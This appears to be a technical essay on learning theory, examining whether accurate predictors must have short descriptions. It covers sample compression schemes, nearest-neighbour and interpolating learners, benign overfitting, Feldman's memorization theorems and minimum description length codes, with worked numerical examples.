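To specify the voters, the compressor sends a set W of training inputs without their labels. Two rules belong to the same cell if they agree on every input in W. For example, three points on a line divide the possible cutoffs into four cells. The players agree beforehand on an order for all the rules, and the first rule in each cell becomes a voter. There are 2^|W| ways to label W, but by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (|W| + 1)^d of them, so there are at most that many cells.

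The players then need weights for the voters. The compressor starts with equal weights. In each of O(d log d) rounds, it finds the training example where the most weight is on the wrong answer and reduces the weight of the voters that got it wrong. It then sends the examples it used, with their labels and some extra bits to record their order. The reconstructor repeats the same updates and averages the weights over all rounds. If *some* weighting of the voters puts at least three quarters of the weight on the correct answer at every training example, this average puts more than half there.

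Choosing W so that such a weighting exists is hard, because the first rule in a cell may be wrong on many training examples even if a later rule in the same cell fits them all. The compressor therefore builds W in rounds, starting with a single cell and all the weight on one rule that fits the sample.

In each round, the compressor moves weight towards the earlier rules in each cell. The weight on the wrong answer at any training example may rise by at most a small fixed amount per round and never above one sixteenth. Cai and colleagues choose the new weights with a two-player game. Each player proposes a permitted weighting, a rule is drawn at random from each weighting, and the player whose rule comes earlier in the order wins. The compressor uses a weighting that no other permitted weighting beats more than half the time.

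The compressor can stop if the first rules in the cells now hold at least a quarter of the total weight. On any example, at most a sixteenth of the total weight is on the wrong answer, so at most a quarter of these rules' weight is on the wrong answer, as the weighting step requires.

Otherwise, the limits on wrong answers must be keeping the weight from moving further. Cai and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that there are then training examples on which earlier and later rules in the same cell often disagree. Adding some of these examples to W splits the cells, with one of two results:

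- If at least half the weight is in cells where a single rule holds most of the cell's weight, one last batch of examples separates each such rule from all the earlier ones. Each becomes the first rule in a new cell, and together they hold more than a quarter of the weight, so the compressor stops.
- If most of the weight is in cells where it is more spread out, O(d log d) examples split those cells enough to raise the entropy of the cell weights by more than 1/128 of a bit, and another round begins.

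The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, which is at most d log₂(|W| + 1). This limit grows only logarithmically with |W|, while every round adds at least a fixed amount of entropy, so the process ends within O(d log d) rounds. Each round has O(d log d) examples, which gives the d² log² d in the theorem.

The theorem describes how the size grows with d, but its constants are very large. For d = 4, the proof's limit on W is more than 77 billion examples, while the direct scheme for rectangles keeps four. The theorem also covers only two labels. According to Cai and colleagues, Pabbaraju proved that with infinitely many possible labels, some learnable classes have no scheme of bounded size, because the message must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the sample size.

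### Efficient learners and exceptions

The 2026 theorem limits the size of the message but not the time needed to find or decode it. Board and Pitt's partial converse, published in full in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992), turns an efficient PAC learner into an efficient Occam algorithm for any class that is *closed under exception lists*. A class is closed in this way if an efficient procedure can take any rule in the class and any finite list of inputs and return another rule in the class that gives the opposite answer on exactly those inputs.

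Decision trees, Boolean circuits and finite automata meet this condition, but rectangles don't, because a rectangle with one interior point removed is no longer a rectangle. For classes that meet it, Board and Pitt interpret their result as an equivalence between learning and data compression.

In their original construction, the predictor's complexity could also grow with 1/δ, so requiring more confidence could make the predictor more complex. Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. The complexity can still grow with the sample size, whereas a compression scheme's message has a fixed maximum size.

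### What this means for premise 2

Both converses concern classes of rules, but premise 2 concerns a particular predictor that somebody already has. The parity example shows the difference. Each rule in its class labels a 20-bit string with the parity of a particular set of bits. If we add two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, any such rule labels the result with the sum of the two strings' labels. A compressor can therefore go through the sample and keep a string only if it is not a sum of strings already kept, so it never keeps more than 20. To label a new string, the reconstructor finds the kept strings that add up to it and adds their labels.

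This scheme almost certainly keeps 20 strings from Program B's 10,000 training examples and rebuilds a predictor that makes no errors on any string. The bound on the rebuilt predictor's true error is 1.5 per cent. The scheme compresses the training labels rather than Program B, which answered the same examples correctly but is wrong on about half of all strings. A predictor trained on a compressible sample is therefore not necessarily compact.

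Goldberg and colleagues note that a predictor rebuilt by a small compression scheme need not have a short description by itself. The reconstructor could, for instance, have the complete parity table built in and need no training examples.

The rebuilt predictor need not belong to the original class. A scheme that always returns a rule from the class is *proper*, and Bourneuf and colleagues constructed proper schemes for certain classes of regions in networks. The general scheme of Cai and colleagues is not proper, because a vote among rectangles may produce a region that is not a rectangle. With d = 4 and only 100 inputs in W, the vote could include about four million rectangles, so a short message can produce a predictor that is slow to evaluate and hard to interpret.

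A scheme may exist but take too long to run. Littlestone and Warmuth give the example of regions made of many rectangles, where finding the smallest number of rectangles that fits a sample is NP-hard. A fast approximation uses about log m times as many rectangles, so it keeps more examples as the sample grows.

The kept examples are a short table. In the parity scheme, the table has 20 rows, each with a string and its label, and the reconstructor uses them to label all 1,048,576 strings correctly. Program B stores 10,000 such rows but returns 0 for any other string. The reconstructor is accurate with fewer rows because of how it combines them, using a method the players fixed before they saw any data.

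## Predictors that store all their data and still generalize

The *nearest-neighbour rule* stores all the examples, whereas the parity scheme keeps only 20. It gives a new input the label of the closest stored input, so it works like Program B but uses a measure of distance instead of a default guess.

### A table with a measure of distance

Suppose the inputs are positions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown cutoff. The rule's answer changes halfway between the last example labelled 0 and the first labelled 1. If these examples are at distances a and b from the cutoff, the rule is wrong only on a stretch of length |a − b|/2. With n examples, a and b each nearly follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so |a − b| also averages about 1/n. The expected error is therefore about 1/(2n), or 0.005 per cent for 10,000 examples.

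The Occam bound for this predictor is vacuous at every sample size. If each row has a 64-bit position and a one-bit label, the bound on true error is about 65 × 0.693, or 45, although error cannot exceed 1. But the two examples next to the cutoff determine all the predictor's answers, and a compression bound that counts only those two gives 0.21 per cent. The program is long because it stores every row, but the function it computes has a short description. Premise 2, the step from low true error to a short description, therefore holds here if we describe the function.

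With noisy labels, the Occam limit fails for functions too. Suppose noise reverses each label with probability 10 per cent, so that every predictor is wrong on at least 10 per cent of fresh examples. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when noise has reversed either the stored label or the new one but not both, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent. Neighbouring labels in a sample of 10,000 differ about 1,800 times, so an exact description of the rule's answers must specify about 1,800 positions. At 64 bits each, the Occam limit on the error rate is about 8, or 800 per cent, although the predictor is right 82 per cent of the time and the best possible is 90.

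Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the general result in 1967. If R* is the lowest error any predictor can achieve, the nearest-neighbour rule's expected error tends to at most 2R*(1 − R*), which is at most twice R*. As examples accumulate, the nearest stored input gets so close to the new one that its label is like a second draw from the new input's label distribution. Their proof put conditions on the data distribution, which Devroye showed to be unnecessary in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981).

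The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data. With a finite sample, accuracy depends heavily on whether the distance measure suits the task. For parity, suppose we measure distance by the number of bits in which two strings differ. The nearest stored string then has the correct label only if that number is even. With Program B's 10,000 examples, the nearest stored string is usually two bits away, and the rule is right about 69 per cent of the time. That is well above the 53 per cent ceiling for a pure table, even though the rule doesn't count ones. With 100,000 examples, the nearest string is usually one bit away, and accuracy falls to about 23 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent only once the sample contains nearly every string.

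### Fitting noisy labels at little cost

An *interpolating learner* fits every training example, including noisy ones. The nearest-neighbour rule is one, and in the noisy threshold task its perfect fit adds eight percentage points to its error. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, constructed an interpolating learner whose extra error shrinks to zero. It takes a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest examples and outputs 1 if the average is above one half. An example at distance r gets a weight proportional to 1/r^δ, where δ is a positive constant. At a stored input the distance is zero and the weight is infinite, so the predictor returns the stored label.

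A wrong label therefore affects predictions only in a small region around its own input. Suppose an example at distance r has weight 1/r, and a mislabelled example is surrounded by 20 correctly labelled ones, all about one unit away. The wrong label outweighs the others only within about a twentieth of a unit of its input. That region has 1/8,000 of the volume of a ball with a radius of one unit in three dimensions, and about one ten-trillionth in ten dimensions.

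The proof requires δ to be less than half the number of dimensions, since otherwise the spikes are too wide. The probability of each label must vary smoothly with the input, and the inputs must be spread fairly evenly over a region without very thin parts. The number of neighbours k must also grow with the sample size, but more slowly. Under these conditions the error approaches the best possible. When the method is used to estimate the probability of a label, it also learns as fast as any method can in the worst case.

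The spikes never disappear, however. If labels are noisy everywhere, then with enough data the predictor disagrees with the best rule at points arbitrarily close to any input. The total probability of these points goes to zero, so a held-out test would rarely include one, but someone searching for them could find them. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly to make a neural network misclassify them.

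A predictor can also fit noise by spreading its effect thinly over many weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studied predictors that output a weighted sum of input features. When there are more features than examples, many choices of weights fit the data perfectly. The learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *least-norm* solution.

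Suppose each of 1,000 training examples has 10 strong features of variance 1 and 100,000 weak features of variance 0.0001, all independent. To fit the noise in one example, the least-norm solution mostly makes tiny changes to the weak features' weights. These changes all push the output in the same direction on that example, but on a new input they push in random directions and largely cancel. Fitting the noise in all 1,000 examples adds error of roughly 1,000/100,000, or 1 per cent, of the noise variance. Estimating the 10 strong weights from noisy data adds about 10/1,000, another 1 per cent.

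This *benign overfitting* needs far more weak features than examples. With only 2,000 weak features, the noise would add at least half its variance to the test error. The weak features' combined variance must also be small compared with the number of examples, or they will absorb the signal as well as the noise. Here the combined variance is 10, which shrinks the strong weights by about 1 per cent. If each weak feature had variance 0.01, the total would be 1,000 and the strong weights would shrink by about half.

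Bartlett and colleagues found that many patterns of feature variance allow benign overfitting if the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. With infinitely many features and fixed variances, only a narrow range does. They also assumed that the best prediction is a linear function of the features. Without that assumption, according to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), the least-norm solution generally stays worse than the best linear predictor, even for inputs that are a standard example of the required pattern. The theorems don't apply directly to deep networks.

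In both constructions, the part that generalizes takes only a few lines to write down. For the weighted neighbours, that part is the distance measure, the weighting formula and the choice of k. For regression, it is the preference for small weights, which works if the signal lies mainly in a few strong features. Nearly all the rest of the description is the stored labels or fitted weights, which include the noise.

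### The shortest program that fits noisy labels

Preferring short programs works less well on noisy data. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) analysed a learner that returns the shortest program that fits every training example. If noise reverses 10 per cent of labels at random, this learner's error approaches 18 per cent. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same error in the threshold task, but for a different reason.

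Suppose Program A, at 500 bits, is the true rule, and noise has reversed 1,000 of 10,000 labels. Adding a list of the exceptions at 21 bits each gives a program of about 21,500 bits. To fit the sample with a shorter program, we can search a fixed list of random-looking functions, each of which marks about a tenth of all strings, until one marks exactly the 1,000 exceptions among the training examples. Specifying that function's place in the list takes about 4,690 bits, because the program no longer has to identify the exceptional strings. But the function also marks about a tenth of all new strings, and reversing Program A's answers on those raises the error from 10 to 18 per cent. The longer program reverses almost none of the new answers, so its error stays close to 10 per cent.

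If we don't count the fixed code that generates the list of functions, the Occam bound is 36 per cent for the shorter program and 149 per cent for the longer one. The shorter program therefore has the better guarantee, although it is less accurate. Both bounds are correct, but the shorter program is shorter here because it fits the noise in fewer bits.

Researchers call overfitting *tempered* if the error on unseen data is worse than the best possible but better than guessing. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for the smallest neural networks that fit noisy data and for networks chosen at random from those that fit it.

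### A network that defeats uniform convergence

Many generalization bounds depend on *uniform convergence*. Such a bound limits the gap between training error and true error for every predictor in a class at once, on all but a fraction δ of samples. A smaller class can give a tighter bound, so Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, restricted the class to the predictors that the learner returns. They found cases where even this bound is nearly vacuous, although every predictor in the class has very low true error.

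Their linear example has a few input features that determine the label and a very large number, D, that are pure noise. The learner makes one pass over m examples and adds each input to its weights or subtracts it, depending on the label. To classify an input, it computes a score that, multiplied by the true label, is positive if the answer is correct. On a training example, the informative features contribute 4 to this product, and the noise features contribute about 32 more because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a fresh example, the informative features still contribute 4, but the noise contribution averages zero. If D is 1,000 times m, the noise contribution typically varies by about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.004 per cent of fresh examples.

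Reversing the sign of all the noise features in the training sample changes each score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. It can't exclude all the reversed samples, because every sample is the reverse of another and none would be left. The bound must therefore hold for some classifier on a sample that the classifier gets entirely wrong, where the gap between its sample error and its true error is almost 100 per cent.

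The same thing happened in a neural network trained in an ordinary way. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were more than 60,000 of them, because its boundary bent around the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple at a large scale and intricate at a small one.

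The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples, although a one-sided bound could in principle avoid this failure. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, low error and a good bound. That bound applies to the simplified classifier, and uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original in this case.

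### How strong a preference for simplicity must be

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, rejects the wider view that such behaviour requires a new theory of generalization, and recommends a very flexible class of predictors with a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions over others that rules none of them out. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. The fitted curve is very nearly straight when the data lie on a straight line, but it bends enough to fit every point when the data are pure noise.

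Bounds that depend on the whole class, such as those using VC dimension, penalize this polynomial for its ability to fit noise. The Occam bound penalizes only the chosen predictor's own description length, so it can give good guarantees for simple predictors in a class of any size. Wilson also describes an experiment with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that isn't a neural network. It fitted a set of labelled photographs perfectly after researchers had altered some of the labels, and it still predicted reasonably well. As they altered more labels, its accuracy fell steadily, and so did the probability it had assigned to the training labels before seeing them, which is closely tied to PAC-Bayes bounds.

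This answers objections based on the size of the class, but Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier raises a different problem. Each sample leaves a different random vector in its weights, so the chosen predictor has no short description. Wilson's bounds still hold for it but guarantee little unless it is first compressed, which changes some of its predictions. How much the bounds explain about real networks therefore depends on how far trained networks can be compressed without losing accuracy.

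The strength of the preference also matters. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analysed a learner that starts from a prior P and chooses its posterior Q by minimizing

n · H(training error of Q) + λ · KL(Q‖P).

H is the entropy in bits, so the first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which of the n training labels are wrong. The second term is the penalty on Q, weighted by λ. Setting λ = 1 corresponds to a form of Bayesian prediction that estimates the noise level from the data.

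Suppose some posterior close to the prior has a true error of 10 per cent. With λ = 1, the learner's error can settle as high as 28 per cent, however much data it gets. If λ shrinks towards zero, the error can approach 100 per cent. To be sure of approaching 10 per cent, the learner must increase λ as the sample size n grows, ideally roughly in proportion to √n. For 10,000 examples and a divergence of 10 bits, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives a λ of about 21. But if λ grows faster than n, the learner mostly ignores the data and stays close to its prior. A soft preference for simplicity can thus guarantee near-best predictions from noisy data, but a preference of fixed strength can't do so for every task.

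### Where the distance comes from

With many input features, even the closest stored example is usually far away. For a simple task with d features, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, derived a guarantee that the error of a pure nearest-neighbour rule falls at a rate of about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. With 20 features, halving the error at that rate takes about a million times as many examples.

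Their own method first trains a network, then stores the errors the network still makes on the training data. For a new input, it uses nearest neighbours to find the errors stored for similar examples and adds them to the network's output. In the simple task, when the network is too limited to represent the target, its error levels off at a fixed value, while the combination's error goes to zero. The method also improved test accuracy on photographs and text. Unlike an entry in a list of exceptions, each stored error also corrects the answers for nearby inputs.

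Wilson points out that a nearest-neighbour rule depends on its distance measure, which should ideally be learned from data. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to estimate the angle can give them similar internal representations. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a nearest-neighbour rule that used a network's internal representations was about as accurate as the network's own classifier. Such a predictor stores every training label, but much of its accuracy comes from the distance measure the network learned. If the predictor contains a model of the process behind the data, as premise 4 requires, that model is more likely to be in the distance measure than in the stored rows.

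## When accurate prediction requires memorizing examples

Interpolating learners can fit noisy labels with little loss of accuracy, but on the tasks where theorists have proved this, other learners do at least as well without fitting the noise. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) describes tasks where a learner that doesn't fit rare examples predicts worse than it could have, even though many of those examples turn out to be useless.

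### A score for memorization

Feldman's definition of *label memorization* compares two training runs. For example i, with input x and label y, the score is

P[h(x) = y after training on the whole sample] − P[h(x) = y after training without example i],

where the probabilities cover any randomness in training. Feldman counts a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5.

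In Program B, a string with label 1 that occurs once in the sample scores 1, because the table would output 0 without it. A string with label 0 scores 0, because the table would output 0 even without it. If a learner learns the parity rule, almost every example scores 0, because the other 9,999 examples are enough to determine the rule.

The average score equals the gap between training error and true error (strictly, the true error after training on one fewer example). For Program B, the average score and the gap are both about 49.5 per cent. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly but gets 25 per cent of test items wrong must therefore have memorized many labels.

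### Why a learner can't skip the useless examples

Feldman's basic model has N separate items, each standing for a group of similar inputs, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. The learner may know how frequencies tend to vary across groups, but not which groups are common. In the simplest version the labels are random, so knowing one item's label doesn't help predict any other's.

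In one of Feldman's cases, half of all draws come from 5,000 items that each have probability 1 in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million items that each have probability 1 in 100 million. A sample of 10,000 will contain about 1,840 items of the first kind that occur exactly once (*singletons*) and about 5,000 of the second kind. Memorizing a singleton of the first kind is useful because the item will come up again, whereas singletons of the second kind are outliers that will almost never return.

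A learner that has seen an item once can't tell whether it is useful or an outlier. The chance that it is useful is about 27 per cent. With two labels, guessing on all the items seen once would add 9.2 percentage points to the error, nearly all of it from the useful ones. The learner can avoid this added error only by memorizing the outliers too.

Feldman's theorem states the cost in general:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong),

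τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here n is the number of examples and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. An item of frequency α occurs exactly once with probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the items that occur once (singletons). Labels are independent of frequency in this model, so each singleton the learner gets wrong adds τ₁ to its expected error.

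Many real data sets have a long tail of rare cases. A standard model is the Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/i. For 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n and that about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common labels, guessing the singletons' labels gets 90 per cent of them wrong, which adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the error. The best possible learner has an error of about 15 per cent.

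Compression, regularization and differential privacy can all limit memorization, which lowers accuracy more where data are scarce. For 5,000 items with Zipf frequencies, capping every memorization score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points with 50,000 samples and by 3.5 points with 10,000. If one model serves a large and a small population, a cap can therefore reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the small one.

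A learner may need to memorize wrong labels as well. If a group has many examples, the other labels can outweigh a wrong one. But a singleton's label is the only direct evidence about its group, so the learner should fit it whenever it is more likely to be right than any alternative. Not fitting it increases the expected error by τ₁ times the difference in probability between that label and the most likely alternative.

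Ignoring items that appear only once in the training data adds almost no error if no items have frequencies near 1/n. Suppose half of all draws are outliers with probability 1 in 200 million each, and every other item occurs at least 22 times on average in n = 10,000 examples. Almost all items that appear only once are then outliers, and ignoring them adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the error, according to Feldman's formula.

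The exact same photograph will practically never recur after training, so changing the predictor's answer on that photograph alone would not affect its accuracy on new data. Feldman therefore assumes that a predictor's answer on a training example resembles its answers on the rest of the group. This holds for the nearest-neighbour rule if the groups are well separated, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers, but for neural networks it is a plausible conjecture.

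### Tests on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorization in neural networks that classify images. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per data set, each on a random 70 per cent of the examples, because retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. For each training image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used the same networks to measure how much each training image affected the answer on each test image.

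In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of randomly chosen images. The images with high scores were a mix of unusual but correctly labelled, ambiguous and mislabelled photographs, as the theory predicts.

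Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounted for almost the whole drop.

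Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the data. Pairs with an effect above 40 points were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80 per cent of the effects were smaller. Removing an image also takes away everything the network could have learned from it, so these experiments don't directly test a learner that sees the image without memorizing its label.

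Differentially private training comes closer to such a test. Feldman cites results in which privately trained models reached 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7 per cent on house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent for the same models trained without privacy. But private training may also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

The network memorized labels in its internal representations rather than in its last layer. Feldman and Zhang kept the internal representations of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. The number of images with memorization scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The representations had already placed memorized images close to others of their class, so the exceptions were not stored in a separate list that could be removed.

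### Storing whole examples

Memorizing a label takes only a few bits, but some tasks require a learner to store much more. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved that on these tasks, given n examples of d bits each, every learner close to the best achievable accuracy must retain a constant fraction of all nd bits. They count only information specific to the sample, which someone who knew the data distribution would still lack. For some tasks, the predictor must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples.

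In one of their tasks, each cluster of bit strings has fixed values at certain positions and random values everywhere else. The learner must identify which cluster a new string belongs to. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters of 10,000-bit strings, each cluster fixes about 650 positions, and the learner sees one string from each cluster.

Someone who knew the fixed positions could store just 17 of them per cluster. A string from another cluster would match all 17 by chance about once in 131,000 tries. Storing a position and its value takes about 14 bits, so this needs roughly 240 bits per cluster.

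The learner can't do this, because in a single string the fixed positions look just like the random ones. It has to compare whole strings. A new string agrees with the stored string from its own cluster in about 5,325 positions, and with any other stored string in about 5,000, give or take 50. The match is clear if the learner keeps all 10,000 positions. If it kept only 240 random ones, the expected number of extra matches would be about one standard deviation, too few to pick out one cluster among 1,000. The formula that Brown and colleagues prove implies that any method with an error of 1 per cent must retain at least about 1,980 bits per string on average, eight times what the informed person needs.

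The second task resembles predicting the next symbol in a text. Each group has its own random string. The learner sees a beginning of random length and must later predict the bit that follows a different beginning of the same string. Any bit it has seen might be the one it must predict. For noiseless strings of up to 1,000 bits, a learner within one percentage point of the best accuracy must keep about 430 of the roughly 500 bits in an average example.

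These are limits on information, so they don't imply that an attacker could extract the examples efficiently. However, Brown and colleagues successfully attacked logistic regression and neural networks in experiments with synthetic data.

### How more data reduces the burden

The lower bound for clusters relies on those with only one example each. If the learner sees two strings from a cluster, it can discard every position where they differ. This removes about half the random positions and nearly doubles the share of fixed positions among the rest. The excess agreement, in standard deviations, is proportional to that share times the square root of the number of positions stored, so the learner can get the same excess by storing about a quarter as many positions.

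Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, proved that this rate is essentially the best possible. A learner that recognises members of one such cluster from n examples must memorize on the order of d/2^(2n) bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as n is at most about log d. For clusters whose members follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around a centre, the requirement falls more slowly, as d/n.

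The proof starts from how weakly a new example is related to the training set. Suppose any summary of the training set contains at most r times as much information about the new example as about the training set. Then a summary with one useful bit about the new example must contain at least 1/r bits about the training set. More training examples raise r and lower this requirement. Subtracting the summary's information about the cluster itself leaves the memorized detail. In a long-tailed mixture, clusters with few examples contribute most to the total, and a larger sample also brings in new rare clusters.

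### Objections to the necessity of memorization

All these theorems assume that the learner can't infer a rare group's label or contents from other groups, as it could if parity determined every label. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that treating groups as independent is a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without that assumption.

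A short rule linking the groups helps only if the learner can find it. Feldman points out that a pseudo-random function could generate the labels. Anyone with the function's short key could compute every label, but the labels would look random to an efficient learner without the key, so the learner would have to memorize them.

The evidence from convex optimization is more disputed. The learner chooses a list of numbers to minimise an average loss, and each example's loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of those numbers. About 1/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest loss, however long the list. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) constructs problems where every learner this accurate has a conditional mutual information (CMI) of at least a constant times 1/ε² on some distribution. If the learner uses no more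 data than necessary, an adversary can therefore recognise a constant fraction of its training examples while rarely mistaking fresh examples for training ones. The CMI bound on the gap between training and true loss is then vacuous, even though the learner comes within ε of the lowest loss.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) replied in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. The hard problems need lists of numbers whose length grows faster than the fourth power of the sample size. Sefidgaran and colleagues project the learned list onto a much shorter one at random, round the result and map it back. They prove that every learner has a counterpart compressed in this way that does not memorize its training data, whatever the distribution, and has a comparable generalization error. Liu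 and colleagues cite the result to caution against applying the claim that memorization is necessary too broadly, since that claim depends on how memorization is defined and how the model is represented.

But "generalization error" here means the gap between training loss and true loss. A predictor that ignores its training data memorizes nothing and has no such gap on average, yet it may be useless. Attias and colleagues' theorem concerns the true loss itself, and implies that a compressed learner that never memorizes will miss the lowest loss by more than ε on at least one distribution. Sefidgaran and colleagues have therefore shown that a small gap doesn't require memorization, but not that high accuracy is always possible without it.

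### Accuracy without a short description

In Feldman's Zipf example with random labels, the best possible predictor is a lookup table. It stores the labels of the roughly 12,700 different items in the sample, guesses the rest, and is right about 85 per cent of the time. The stored labels alone take about 42,000 bits, and because they are random, no code can shorten them on average.

Premise 2, the inference from low true error to a short description, therefore fails for some learners that work from limited data. In this example, no learner could be as accurate with a much shorter description. Common items repeat, so the lookup table grows more slowly than the sample, and a PAC-Bayes bound with a uniform prior limits its error to about 44 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing.

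A defender could restrict premise 2 to tasks where most of the probability lies in well-represented groups, or where the learner can find a rule that links the rare ones. Held-out accuracy alone can't show whether a task is of this kind, but removing training examples gives some indication. When Feldman and Zhang removed the paired training images from CIFAR-100, the network kept most of its overall accuracy. The remaining accuracy could come from a compact rule, from memorized images that each help only a little, or from both.

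## Measuring learned structure by the length of a code

A compact rule and a store of memorized examples can earn the same test score, but with enough data the rule lets us describe the labels in fewer bits. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle uses this difference to choose between models. In its oldest version, which Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, we choose the model H that minimises

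L(H) + Σ log₂(1/P(y | x, H)).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels y to someone who already has the model and the inputs x. This is a *two-part code* because the sender transmits the model first and then the labels. Quinlan and Rivest used one to judge their decision tree for Saturday mornings.

The code length has to include the bits that describe the model, because a large enough collection of models always contains one that fits the data perfectly. Grünwald and Roos explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) that a code prevents this kind of overfitting because the probabilities it assigns to all possible data sets sum to at most 1, so a better fit to some data sets means a worse fit to others.

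### A table breaks even at best

Suppose we want to send the labels of 10,000 different 20-bit strings. The labels follow parity, except that noise has reversed 1 per cent of them. With no model, each label takes one bit, or 10,000 bits in all. Program A takes 500 bits to send, and we give each of its answers a probability of 0.99. Each of the 9,900 labels it gets right then takes 0.0145 bits, and each of the 100 it gets wrong takes 6.64 bits. The labels take 808 bits, so the program and labels together take 1,308 bits.

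A lookup table only moves bits from the data part to the model part. Storing all the labels takes 10,000 bits, and storing half of them takes 5,000 and leaves 5,000 to send. Adding a list of exceptions to Program A doesn't help, because specifying which 100 of the 10,000 strings are exceptions takes about 803 bits, almost exactly the number it removes from the data part. A table saves bits only if inputs repeat. If a string occurs five times, storing its label adds one bit to the model part and removes five from the data part.

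The best choice also depends on the amount of data. Program A is 500 bits long and saves 0.92 bits per label, so it shortens the total message only if there are at least 544 labels. With only 300, sending the labels as they are takes fewer bits. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) therefore call memorization the rational solution when there are too few data to justify the bits needed to describe a structured model.

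### Paying for each label before training on it

Two-part codes work badly for neural networks if we write out the weights. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels of 50,000 photographs in ten classes. The *prequential code*, which goes back to papers by Rissanen and Philip Dawid in 1984, avoids this cost. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and they agree on a network, its starting weights, a training procedure and a random seed. For each example in turn, they do the following:

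1. Both run their copy of the network on the input, which gives a probability for every possible label.
2. The sender transmits the true label, using log₂(1/p) bits if the network gave it probability p.
3. Both train their copy on the example and move on to the next one.

The total code length is the sum of log₂(1/p) over all the examples. It equals the area under the curve of the network's loss on each new example, measured just before the network trains on that example. The receiver ends up with the same trained network as the sender without being sent any weights, so having more weights doesn't make the code longer unless the network predicts worse during training.

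Suppose 1,000 different inputs have binary labels, with both labels equally common. A learner that only stores examples has never seen the next input, so it can do no better than give each label probability 1/2, and it needs 1,000 bits to encode all the labels. Another learner also gives each label probability 1/2 for the first 50 examples, which takes 50 bits, and then finds the rule. If it gives the correct label probability 0.999 from then on, the other 950 labels take 1.4 bits in total, for a code of 51.4 bits. It should not assign a label probability 1, because the other label would then need infinitely many bits if it occurred. At 0.999, one wrong answer adds about 10 bits.

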